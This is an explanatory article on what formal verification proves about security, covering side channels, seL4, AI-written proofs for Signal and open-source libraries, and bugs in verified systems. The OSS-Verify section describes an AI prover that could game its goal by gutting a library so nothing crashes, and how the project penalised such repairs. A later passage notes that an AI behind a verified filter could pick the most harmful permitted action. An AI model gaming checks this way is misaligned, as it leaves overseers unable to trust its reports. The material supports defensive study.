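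ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches. The seventh involved creating several enclaves, which the tool couldn't yet do. ALVIE also confirmed that later versions of Sancus had fixed the six, but the latest version leaked in two new ways. In the model, when an enclave tries to use memory outside its own area, the processor stops it and runs a routine the attacker controls. The real processor resets itself instead. Suppose an enclave branches on a secret, and one branch starts with a forbidden memory access while the other starts with an instruction that does nothing. The attacker times an interrupt to arrive during that first instruction. The processor resets before it can respond if the instruction is the forbidden access, but responds normally if it is the other one, so the attacker learns the secret. The second attack works the same way with an explicit reset instruction, which the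 model forbids enclaves to use.

When ALVIE finds no attack, its guarantee is only statistical. With the settings Busi and colleagues used, each learned machine has at least a 99% chance of being wrong on at most 1% of sequences, weighted by how often the tool would generate them. Real attackers don't choose sequences at random, and they may have abilities that the simulated attacker lacks.

Making the processor raise exceptions as the model does would not have been enough, because the model itself was flawed. Busi, Degano and colleagues describe the flaw in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*. In their example, an enclave tries to write to forbidden memory in both branches. One branch does nothing for two cycles and then attempts a four-cycle write, while the other attempts a six-cycle write immediately. Both cause an exception after six cycles, so an attacker without interrupts can't tell them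 apart. An attacker can distinguish them with an interrupt that arrives just after the branch. The first enclave is then in a one-cycle instruction, so the processor responds to the interrupt, while the second is in the middle of its write, so the exception takes priority.

The published theorem was therefore false. It had a pen-and-paper proof, and a proof checker should have rejected the faulty step. The proposed repair measures the delay before an exception from the start of the forbidden write instead of from its end. The exceptions then come after eight cycles in one branch and six in the other, so even an attacker without interrupts can tell the branches apart. The enclave still leaks, but the repair restores the theorem because a programmer who checks the enclave only against this weaker attacker will now notice the leak.

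### Where the list of channels comes from

On an optimistic reading of this history, researchers can specify any channel once they know about it, and can do so in general terms. *SemPat* (Godbole, Manerkar and Seshia, 2024) compares speculative noninterference with tools that search programs for known patterns of attack. A pattern consisting of a branch followed by two memory reads misses a program that does the first read before the branch, even though that program can leak in the same way. A hyperproperty about the cache catches the leak in both cases. But it misses leaks through the speed of a multiplication unless someone adds that speed to the list of what attackers can observe.

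On a pessimistic reading, the list will always depend on what people happen to discover. Böhme argues that to recover seL4's confidentiality guarantee, its developers would have to formalize every way a processor's shortcuts can depend on secrets, including shortcuts nobody has invented yet. He suggests using each new attack as a counterexample to improve the methods, without expecting a final guarantee. Fabian and colleagues also write that researchers lack a precise understanding of how current processors guess.

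For the commercial chips in most offices, there is currently no proof that the list of known channels is complete, since outsiders find channels by testing and the manufacturers' designs are probably too complex for current proof methods. For a small open processor, researchers can prove that the design affects the attacker's observations only in ways that a contract permits. Such a proof covers every mechanism in the design, including those nobody had thought of as channels. Someone still has to choose what the attacker observes, however, and most proofs assume that the attacker does not measure the chip's power use or radio emissions or deliberately cause faults in it, although researchers have verified the Ibex processor against power measurements.

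Until such proofs exist for commercial processors, a network's owner can at least avoid running strangers' programs on machines that handle secrets. This prevents attacks that need a program on the same processor, but not those that only time replies over the network.

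## Does proving correct behaviour rule out attacks that nobody listed?

Timing leaks are hard to rule out because someone has to list what an attacker can observe. Ruling out another large class of attacks may not require a list. Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, argues in the 2026 essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that if a program provably does its job, attackers can't take it over, whatever method they try.

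The attacks Chlipala has in mind let someone run their own code on a machine over the network. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program might reserve 64 bytes of memory for each request but never check the request's length, so a longer request overwrites the neighbouring memory. If the program keeps the address of its next instructions there, an attacker can replace it with the address of instructions in the request. Engineers made such attacks harder by placing code at unpredictable addresses, among other measures, and attackers learned to combine fragments of code already on the machine. In a related attack, SQL injection, a database treats text a user types into a form as a command.

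A defender who tries to list every such trick will probably miss some, including those nobody has invented yet. Chlipala notes that people have already used the AI model Mythos to find new vulnerabilities in widely used software, and that superintelligent systems may find old ones that human hackers never noticed.

### The argument in sets

Let *A* be the set of traces that the specification allows, and let *R* be the set of traces that the system can produce, given any input anyone could send. A proof of correctness shows that every trace in *R* is also in *A* (*R* ⊆ *A*).

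Suppose that some request would let an attacker run any code they liked, and let *J* be the set of traces they could then cause. Someone could send that request, so the system can produce all of these traces. So *J* ⊆ *R*, and therefore *J* ⊆ *A*. But an attacker who can run any code can make the machine do anything software can make it do, including something the specification forbids, so *J* contains a trace outside *A*. This is a contradiction, so no such request exists.

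A proof can rule out code injection even if the specification never mentions it, as long as the specification forbids something that injected code could do. The attacker's goal doesn't matter. An attacker might plan to leave the program's replies untouched and use the processor's spare time to crack passwords. But the request that let them in would also let somebody else send forbidden replies, so the proof rules it out.

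This argument doesn't rule out every attack. Some attacks give only partial control, so their *J* is smaller. If all of *J* lies inside *A*, there is no contradiction, and the attack may be possible even though the proof is correct.

### What the proof has to cover

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. One possible specification is "if a request contains two positive numbers, the service replies with their sum". This is too weak because it allows any behaviour after a request that contains 80 letters. Jaeger and Hardin's example of the missing file has the same problem.

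The proof also has to cover the machine code. A proof about the service's abstract design could treat a request as a list of any length, with no neighbouring memory to overwrite. The design could then be proved correct while a C program based on it still contained the buffer overflow. A proof about the C program would have to show that the program never writes past the end of the 64 bytes. Even then, a faulty compiler could reintroduce the error in the machine code.

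Finally, the model of the machine has to be accurate. Suppose it keeps instructions and data in two separate memories, while the real machine keeps them in one. No trace in the model then contains the event "the processor runs part of a request as code", so the set *R* in the proof leaves out some of what the real machine can do. Hardware faults such as row-hammer cause the same problem.

### Testing the argument on the adding service

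Chlipala considers two specifications for the service. One states exactly which sum it should send in response to each request. The other requires only that every number it sends be positive. Chlipala argues that even the second rules out injection of arbitrary code, because injected code could make the service send zero, which would violate the specification.

A proof that a service sends only correct output rules out takeovers of the code that controls what it sends, but not of all code on the machine. Suppose the service must send only positive numbers, and a programmer builds it in two parts. A large part works out the answer. A short final part, isolated from the first, passes the answer on if it is positive and otherwise sends 1. One can then prove that every output is positive by studying only the short part and the isolation. The large part may be full of buffer overflows. The proof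 still holds if an attacker takes over the large part and runs any code there, because the short part still sends only positive numbers.

This attacker could make the service give wrong sums, for instance in a company's accounts. They could also ask for 1 + 1 and receive a number that another customer had submitted. If the machine holds a 256-bit encryption key and each reply can be any positive number up to 64 bits long, five replies are enough to leak the whole key.

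The exact specification prevents all of this because it permits only one reply to each request. It should also state that the service sends nothing else. Otherwise, a bug that forwards junk mail to strangers would break no rule as long as the sums stayed correct. The table compares the loose specification with a strict one, which requires the service to answer every request with the right sum or an error message and to send nothing else.

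| Attack | Every number sent is positive | Exact replies and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Injected code controls what the service sends | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The service returns a wrong but positive sum | Possible | Ruled out |
| A reply contains another customer's number | Possible | Ruled out |
| A malformed request crashes the service | Possible | Ruled out |
| The timing of replies reveals an encryption key | Possible | Possible |
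| Attackers take over a network card that the model omits | Possible | Possible |

The strict specification fails in the last two rows because its traces don't record the times of replies or anything the network card does by itself. A network card can contain its own processor, and attackers who control that processor may be able to send their own packets or change a sum after the verified program has sent it.

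### Attacks that give partial control

Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who can't run code but can interfere with a system in other ways. If they can overwrite its stored data, either the data wasn't important or they can easily make the system break its specification by changing it. The same goes for tampering with sensors, or with the logic that controls what the system does in the world.

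But the argument only shows that such data is unimportant to the specification. Suppose the adding service records how many sums each customer has requested, so that its owner can bill them. Changing this record never affects a sum, so an attacker who changes it doesn't violate even the strict specification above. The owner, who loses money, would still consider the record important.

Another of Chlipala's examples is a shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating the last order. Chlipala argues that even a loose specification, such as "never place an order that exceeds the credit limit", would rule out the bug, since the repeated order might be huge. However, that depends on where the agent checks the limit. If it checks just before placing each order, it will refuse any repeat that exceeds the limit but place all the others. The agent then satisfies the specification but may still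 place many orders the customer didn't want.

This matters for AI systems because people may not be able to specify everything such a system should do. Chlipala expects a superintelligent system to have too much freedom to be specified concisely, but argues that any useful specification would still forbid something, and so would keep attackers from running arbitrary code. But if a small verified filter enforces the specification, an attacker might subvert the AI behind it and choose whichever permitted action does the most harm.

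Chlipala adds that the argument covers attackers who tamper with machine-learning training data only if the learned component is an implementation detail that the specification doesn't mention. Many current AI systems rely on learned components for their main job, and nobody can prove in advance that these components won't behave unexpectedly.

### A lightbulb with a proof from packet to processor

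The argument's conditions can hold in practice, at least for a very simple device. Chlipala cites a controller that switches a lightbulb on and off on command from the internet. Its specification describes how the network protocol should work and doesn't mention attacks. Chlipala says the proof still rules out a crafted packet that takes over the device and adds it to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines.

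In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (2020), Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues started with an ordinary version of the lightbulb, in which a commercial microcontroller ran C code compiled with a standard compiler. They then wrote replacements for the hardware and the software in Coq, a proof checker, and showed that the new hardware worked with the conventional software and that the new software worked with the conventional hardware.

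Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) present the finished proof in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*. In their system, an Ethernet card receives a packet, a driver (the program that operates the card) fetches its contents, and an application decides whether the packet contains a valid command. A compiler has translated both programs into machine code, which runs on a processor that the team also designed and verified. One machine-checked theorem covers the application, driver, compiler and processor together. The team ran the processor by loading its design onto a reconfigurable chip.

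Each layer of the proof relies on a specification of the one below, such as the definition of the programming language, which for a popular language can be as long as a book. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an earlier post on Chlipala's blog, explains why we don't have to trust these middle specifications, since mistakes in them don't invalidate the final theorem. Suppose the application's proof assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list gives a safe default value, while the compiler's proof treats such a read as an error, after which the compiled program may do anything. Each proof could be correct on its own, even though the compiler might remove a safety check that the application needs.

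When the team tries to join the two proofs, however, the attempt fails and reveals the mismatch, because the compiler's theorem doesn't establish what the application's proof assumes. If the proofs do join, any remaining mistakes in the intermediate specifications don't affect the final theorem. An auditor needs to read only the top specification, which covers the device's behaviour, and the bottom one, which defines the language of the hardware design.

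Erbsen's 2023 thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, gives another reason for joining proofs: it is extremely difficult to say in isolation what a component should do.

The same group later verified a garage-door opener, for a garage made of Lego, that opens and closes the door only for the holder of a private key. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues prove that all the opener's software is correct, though this time not the processor. They state the theorem in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of the encryption. The theorem includes a fixed limit on memory use, so no sequence of packets can make the software run out of memory.

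Erbsen and colleagues believe this is the first proof about a full software stack to model both incoming and outgoing network traffic. Outgoing traffic matters because a specification can forbid only packets that the model includes. Erbsen's thesis also describes a proof that a server of this kind always eventually returns to a state that meets its specification, so a hostile packet can't make it hang forever.

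Erbsen and colleagues do not list the Ethernet card among the parts that the lightbulb proof covers, so the proof does not rule out attacks on the card, just as the strict specification did not rule them out for the adding service. Chlipala nevertheless describes the proof as covering all the digital parts of the system.

### Adding a requirement that everyone had left out

The essay's example of a requirement that people overlooked is that a system must not leak secrets through timing. Chlipala still argues that there is "great power" in having to state only a system's top-level requirements, without worrying about every vulnerability in the details.

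The programming language behind both devices is a good test of this reply. Its original definition covered results, memory, inputs and outputs, but not leaks through timing. So a compiler could satisfy its specification and still let a secret determine where a temporary block of memory goes. The program's results would be the same, but someone who could observe which addresses it used might learn the secret.

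Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, added the missing dimension. Like the constant-time rule, their definition treats branches and memory addresses as leaked. If a program reads a username *u*, which it may reveal, and a passphrase *s*, which it may not, there must be a function *f* such that, for every *u* and *s*,

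leak = *f*(*u*).

The function *f* must be the same for all passphrases. If the specification required only that each passphrase *s* have some suitable *f*, one could choose, for the passphrase "tulip", the function that always returns "tulip". A program that leaked every passphrase in full would then satisfy the specification, even though the formula looks the same. Fixing *f* also lets one check each run by itself, whereas most proofs of noninterference compare pairs of runs.

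Conoly and colleagues proved that some core cryptographic programs satisfy a requirement of this kind after compilation. Their theorems cover the machine code, but they left the matching proofs about the processor for later work.

This partly supports Chlipala's reply. A single top-level requirement now covers every branch and memory access in a program, so nobody has to list the ways particular code might leak through them. The defender has replaced a list of attacks with a much shorter list of the ways a system can affect the outside world. But somebody still has to write that list, and even a well-known item can be missing from it for years. This work on timing, for example, appeared four years after the lightbulb's proof.

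### What an attacker could still do

If the conditions hold, the argument rules out every attack that works by making verified software break its specification. This includes buffer overflows, injected commands, programs assembled from existing code, and any similar attacks invented later. An attacker's skill makes no difference because there is no such flaw to find, so even an AI far better than people at finding bugs would have no more success than a beginner against the garage-door opener's software.

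If the owner keeps the private key on an ordinary phone, an attacker could still break into the phone, copy the key and open the door. The door opener would work exactly as specified, since it is supposed to open the door for whoever holds the key. An attacker could also trick the owner into opening the door, or cut the network cable to keep the door shut. The theorem doesn't cover timing leaks, attacks on the Ethernet card or physical tampering with the chip, so those are possible too.

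A proof closes the gap between the specification and the program. The LessWrong forum post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes what remains as the gap between the world and the specification. Because of side channels, the post recommends treating formal verification as one layer of defence among several, and says that position papers have caused problems by taking the opposite view.

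Proving correct behaviour also does little to protect machines meant to run other people's programs, such as cloud servers. Their specifications have to let customers run almost any code, so the specifications can restrict only how that code affects everyone else.

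## How much of a real system's security has been specified and proved?

The seL4 kernel has to run programs that its developers have never seen, and its proofs show that it limits what those programs can do to one another. People spent many years writing those proofs. In October and November 2026, three groups published proofs about other real software, and AI did much of the work. These newer proofs cover part of the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, parts of 123 open-source libraries, and a program for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers.

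### The seL4 kernel

seL4 has several proofs that build on each other. The largest shows that about 10,000 lines of the kernel's C code do what a specification prescribes for each request a program can make. Another, available on some processors, shows that the compiled machine code does the same as the C code. Heiser (2026) explains why this second step matters. The compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines and is probably buggy, and it may interpret ambiguous parts of the C language differently from the proofs. An automatic tool therefore checks the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

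The security proofs build on these and show that a kernel that follows the specification keeps programs apart. Suppose a company runs its email program in one compartment and stores its encryption keys in another. If attackers take over the email program through a buffer overflow, the integrity theorem implies that they can't change the keys, and the confidentiality theorem implies that they can't read them, except perhaps through channels the model leaves out. But they can still read all the company's email, because the email program is allowed to. The kernel's specification covers the separation between programs, but not what any program should do.

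The theorems also depend on how the owner arranges the compartments. Integrity requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other's memory. The theorems guarantee confidentiality between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a timetable, but not between programs in the same domain. For some versions of the kernel, seL4's developers have also verified a program that sets up the arrangement from a description when the computer starts, but the owner still has to describe the right arrangement.

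On August 21, 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced that it had proved confidentiality for seL4 on the 64-bit ARM architecture. It had proved functional correctness on the same architecture in 2024 and integrity in 2025. Until June 2026, developers who wanted the confidentiality guarantee had to fix each domain's share of time for as long as the system ran. A change Proofcraft made that month lets them load several timetables, for example one with long turns while programs start up and another with short turns afterwards.

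Most of the published assumptions concern things outside the proof, such as the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code, but one concerns the proof itself. That one is about virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that translates the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory. Wrong settings could change what the kernel reads and writes while it runs. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally, which seL4's developers justified by listing the conditions the kernel must meet and proving that it meets them. The proof checker doesn't confirm that the list is complete, so, they write, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

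The assumption that devices with direct access to memory behave properly matters for ordinary servers, because most disks and network cards have such access. Somebody therefore has to verify their drivers too. Many computers have hardware that can confine a device to its own part of memory, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes this hardware into account.

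The proofs also do not cover the version of seL4 that runs a single kernel across several processor cores, and people have found defects in that version. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a proof for several cores. Proofcraft is working on a simpler arrangement, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

Each new feature needs its own proof too. In June 2026, Proofcraft finished a functional correctness proof for a version of seL4 designed for systems such as cars, where critical and less critical programs share a processor. The proof is for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, and Proofcraft is still adapting it to 64-bit ARM. A car maker who wants this version on an ARM chip can't yet rely on the proofs, even though the standard version has them.

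The first correctness proof for the seL4 kernel ran to about 200,000 lines. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED*, a paper on what AI-written proofs leave out, that the kernel took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Because verification took so much work, hardly any other software was verified to the same standard.

### Signal's encryption

Signal's developers publish a library called libsignal, which contains the code that encrypts messages. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents, proved that part of it has four security properties. Chaudhuri and colleagues list them as:

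- Handshake secrecy: when two people first make contact, an eavesdropper can't learn the key they agree on.
- Authentication: a message that seems to come from Alice really does.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again, because the two devices keep mixing new random values into their keys.

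The last two properties show how much detail an attacker model may need. "The attacker can't read Alice's messages" is too strong, since someone who has just stolen her current key can read the message it protects. A precise statement has to define which keys the attacker may steal, when, and which messages should stay secret anyway. A proof that assumed the attacker could steal no keys would be easier, but it would establish neither property.

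A human-guided agent first wrote Signal's security goals as statements in Lean. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification before the agents tried to prove anything. Other agents then worked on the proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean confirmed that it established the approved statement, so the agents could not succeed by proving an easier one.

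The proofs are about machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, so they depend on a mathematical description of what each ARM instruction does rather than on the compiler. This description and the security specifications make up the 26,000 lines that people have to trust, one for every 250 lines of proof. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof at over three million lines, about half the length given in the paper. The difference matters little for trust, since Lean checks every line.

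#### Two ways to describe an attacker

AlphaProof Code produced two kinds of proof, which describe the attacker differently. In a symbolic proof, like Paulson's for the authentication protocol, the attacker can intercept, copy, combine and resend messages, but can open an encrypted message only with the right key. This fixed list of operations may leave something out, as Paulson's did.

In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can run any feasible computation on them. Such a proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its building blocks, such as the cipher. The result typically has the form

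Pr(the protocol is broken) ≤ *n* × Pr(a building block is broken) + *ε*,

where *n* grows with the number of conversations and *ε* is tiny. If the chance of breaking a building block is 2⁻¹²⁸ and *n* is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, the first term is 2⁻⁸⁸. No list of operations limits this attacker. But the proof has to assume that the building blocks are secure, and nobody has proved that for the ciphers people use in practice.

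According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could break some of the older mathematics Signal relies on, and an eavesdropper could record messages now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Signal's handshake therefore also uses a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. The proof that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a quantum computer is symbolic, so unlike the computational proofs, it depends on a complete list of the attacker's possible operations.

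#### A test program in place of the app

Because a library runs only when another program calls it, DeepMind and Google researchers linked libsignal to a small command-line program and verified the two together. The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages, so the proofs don't cover group chats. They also don't cover key generation, so the theorem would still be true if a faulty phone chose its keys from only a million possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

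Ganglani adds that the proofs don't cover crashes, memory leaks or the Signal app itself. Spyware on a phone could read messages from the screen after the library had decrypted them correctly. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, but the theorem covers only one compiled program. Even a different build of libsignal has different machine code, so somebody would have to repeat at least part of the proof for it.

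Proofs about source code don't have this limitation, but they require trust in the compiler. Slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describe a separate public project called Signal Shot, which aims to verify Signal's Rust code.

Despite these limits, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Earlier protocol proofs usually covered a design, so the code could still contain mistakes. The work took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

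### Test programs for 123 libraries

DeepMind needed experts to write and approve a specification for one library. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem wanted proofs about many libraries, so they looked for existing specifications.

*OSS-Verify*, a project by Anthropic and Theorem, takes its specifications from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. Each project in OSS-Fuzz supplies at least one fuzz harness, a short test program that passes the input to the library. For a compression library, a harness might compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if it differs from the original. The specification in *OSS-Verify* is that the test passes for every input.

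Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It also inserts checks that turn most memory errors into crashes, so that the program can't silently read or write the wrong memory.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem to prove. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
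3. Anthropic's AI model Claude writes a proof for the proof checker Rocq (formerly called Coq).
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, the software generates a new theorem about the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

In the fourth step, the AI could cheat by "repairing" a library through removing most of its functionality, because removed code can't crash. The project therefore penalized repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and kept a record of every change for people to audit.

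The theorem guarantees that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally without a memory error or a failed check, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory. Claude proved this for 239 harnesses. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The project also found hundreds of bugs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), some had gone undetected for years. A few appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

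These theorems rule out buffer overflows and similar errors in the runs they cover, but a program can finish normally and still give a wrong answer. An image library that returned the wrong picture would satisfy such a theorem unless its harness checked the picture.

#### A bug in a library with a valid proof

More seriously, each theorem covers the library only as its harness uses it. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small example library that opens a block of data, reads it in pieces and closes it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total size. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read correctly copies 40 bytes, leaving 24. The second also copies 40, because 40 is less than 64, and the last 16 of those bytes come from beyond the end of the data, where they might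 hold part of a password.

The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the total size equals the remaining size, so the mistake has no effect. Claude could correctly prove that no input crashes this harness, but any program that read the data in two pieces would still trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues measured how much real harnesses leave out, using 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had released. On average, the harness called 22.1% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib, a compression library, 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format, and 0.7% for Varnish, which speeds up websites. These percentages can understate coverage, because a function the harness calls may call others internally. They can also overstate it. The harness for cgif, an image library, calls every function,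 but may call them in only one order.

Lim and colleagues propose a broader kind of test program, a verification harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open" followed by "read 40 bytes" twice. The harness skips any instruction that breaks the library's rules, such as reading before opening. A proof about the harness would cover every program that follows the rules. Agents wrote harnesses for all 29 libraries, and people reviewed them. The harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them found new bugs.

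These harnesses are harder to prove correct. A prover can follow a fixed sequence of calls from beginning to end, but when there may be any number of calls in any permitted order, it has to find a fact that stays true after each call, much as in the file server's proof. In the example, the fact is that the current position never goes past the end of the data. The faulty function breaks it, because after two reads the position is 80 and the data ends at 64. In a real library, the fact may have to describe thousands of linked pieces of memory. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

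Even a successful proof would assume that every program calling the library follows the rules, so the library's users would have to prove that about each of their programs.

### An ordinary Linux program

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V. Most people also use glibc, a large library of basic functions that comes with most versions of Linux, while the RISC-V proofs use a much simpler alternative called musl.

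Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder it is to verify programs that use the common combination of glibc and x86. Even the simplest C program has to run glibc's start-up code before its own first line. On x86, that code executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl's start-up code does on RISC-V. It also calls a function that compares two strings. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the version glibc chooses on the processor Leip's team used is hand-optimized for speed and has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

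The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began modelling x86 and Linux in September 2026, and by October 30 they had a proof about a complete program. The proof covers the program from launch to exit, including how it obtains memory, reads input and writes output. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The program may crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, such as what it can print.

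The proof depends on several assumptions that might not hold for an ordinary user. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, because glibc selects different code on different chips. Every request to Linux for memory must succeed, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The model also allows only one thread, so the program can't do several things at once the way most servers do.

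### The four cases compared

All four cases require trust in a proof checker and in the hardware. The table lists their other main features.

| | seL4 | Signal | Open-source libraries | x86 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | Correct behaviour and isolation between compartments | Secrecy and authenticity of messages, with protection after some key thefts | No crashes, memory errors or failed checks | Every run that reaches the program's own code ends as specified |
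| Boundary | The kernel, in certain versions and on certain processors | A test program for one-to-one chats, without key generation | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | One complete program |
| Main assumptions | Correct assembly and start-up code, well-behaved devices, no channels outside the model | Secure building blocks or a complete list of the attacker's operations | RISC-V, one thread, inputs under 64 MB | A particular processor, one thread, no refused memory requests |
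| Proof | About 200,000 lines at first, and about 20 person-years | About 6.5 million lines in four weeks | About 180 million lines | About six weeks, including the model |
| What people have to check | The theorems and about 1,500 lines of unproved code, among other things | About 26,000 lines | The test programs and the models of RISC-V and Linux | The theorem and the model of x86 and Linux |

These proofs don't fit together into a proof about a single server, such as one that runs Signal's library and a verified compression library on seL4. The compression proof is about RISC-V machine code and the Signal proof is about ARM machine code, so they can't both apply to the same processor. The library proofs also assume that the program runs on Linux. Since seL4 is a different kernel, somebody would have to build a layer on top of it and prove that the layer behaves like the model of Linux.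 The proofs are also written in three languages, Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, so even stating a combined theorem would take a lot of translation.

Three of the four cases concern a single computer. The Signal proofs cover what an attacker can do to messages travelling between two devices, but only for one protocol, and a device on an office network may use dozens. In a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Anjana Rajan warns that each part may behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole remains unpredictable (seL4, 2026).

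### What people still have to read

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for proofs, though the cases are too different to measure the reduction exactly. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, provides a better comparison. He used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for programs that handle digital money. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas. According to Lean FRO, he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

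People have kept more control over specifications than over proofs. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement similar to DeepMind's. Over 1,595 sessions, agents wrote proofs for one function of a decompression library. People decided on the models and specifications, which the agents could change only with human approval. The resulting theorems cover memory errors and also state that if the verified code finishes, its result is right. This is a stronger property than not crashing, and someone had to define the right result in order to state it.

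In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck. They describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to ask Claude to express a piece of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this good news, but point out that it doesn't establish that the software is correct. If the same AI writes the program's model, specification and proof, a mistake about what the program is for can appear in all three, and the proof checker will accept it.

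Human review therefore limits how much people can specify, even when proofs take almost no effort. Lim and colleagues didn't write verification harnesses for OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic. Each offers more than 2,000 functions. A harness covering them all would be too long to review properly, and Lim and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an unreviewed harness as a specification.

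## How do omissions in a specification come to light?

People have found most of the known omissions in specifications by testing or attacking the finished system, much as they would have if it had no proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data, so that the service continues if one server crashes. Their developers had proved that the servers keep these copies consistent in certain ways. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

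- Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the tools that ran the proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. A sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12 such errors. They explain that verified code can violate a proved property only if the specification or the tools contain a matching error. In the shim layer, by contrast, a single mistake is enough to cause a bug.

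One of Verdi's bugs was a command injection, which a proof of correctness is supposed to rule out. Verdi's communication code used line breaks to separate commands, but clients could put line breaks in record names. A client could therefore ask for a record whose name contained a line break and a second command. The server carried out both commands and sent two replies, although the client expected one. From then on, each reply answered the previous request, so a client that asked for record 1 could receive record 2. Chlipala's argument still applies to the verified part, but the proof covered only what happened after the unverified code had split the text into commands.

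Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose one user posts a question and another posts an answer. If the network then delivers a second copy of an old packet, that copy can overwrite the question with earlier text. A third user would then see the answer without the question, which Chapar was supposed to prevent. The developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes, and suggested several fixes.

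Another bug was in Verdi code that the proof did cover. When a server recovered from a crash, the leading server listed the requests that the recovering server had missed, using a function that called itself once for each request and took more memory each time. If there were more than 500,000 missed requests, the leader ran out of memory and crashed. The next leader could crash in the same way, until the whole service was down. The function's result was correct, but the proof did not account for memory use, unlike the later proof about the garage-door opener.

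IronFleet's bug was in the specification. If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and a server shouldn't add 10 to an account twice because the first reply got lost. IronFleet prevented this, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew this, and that linearizability, the property they had proved, does not include this protection as they understand the term. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether the specification omitted something therefore depends on what its users expect, and Fonseca and colleagues argue that most users would expect this protection.

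The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which read only the first message from the proof software. If a later message reported that the proof software had crashed, the tool missed it and marked the program as verified, even if the program asserted something false. Even a complete specification would not have prevented this. The proof software did crash, because the download combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

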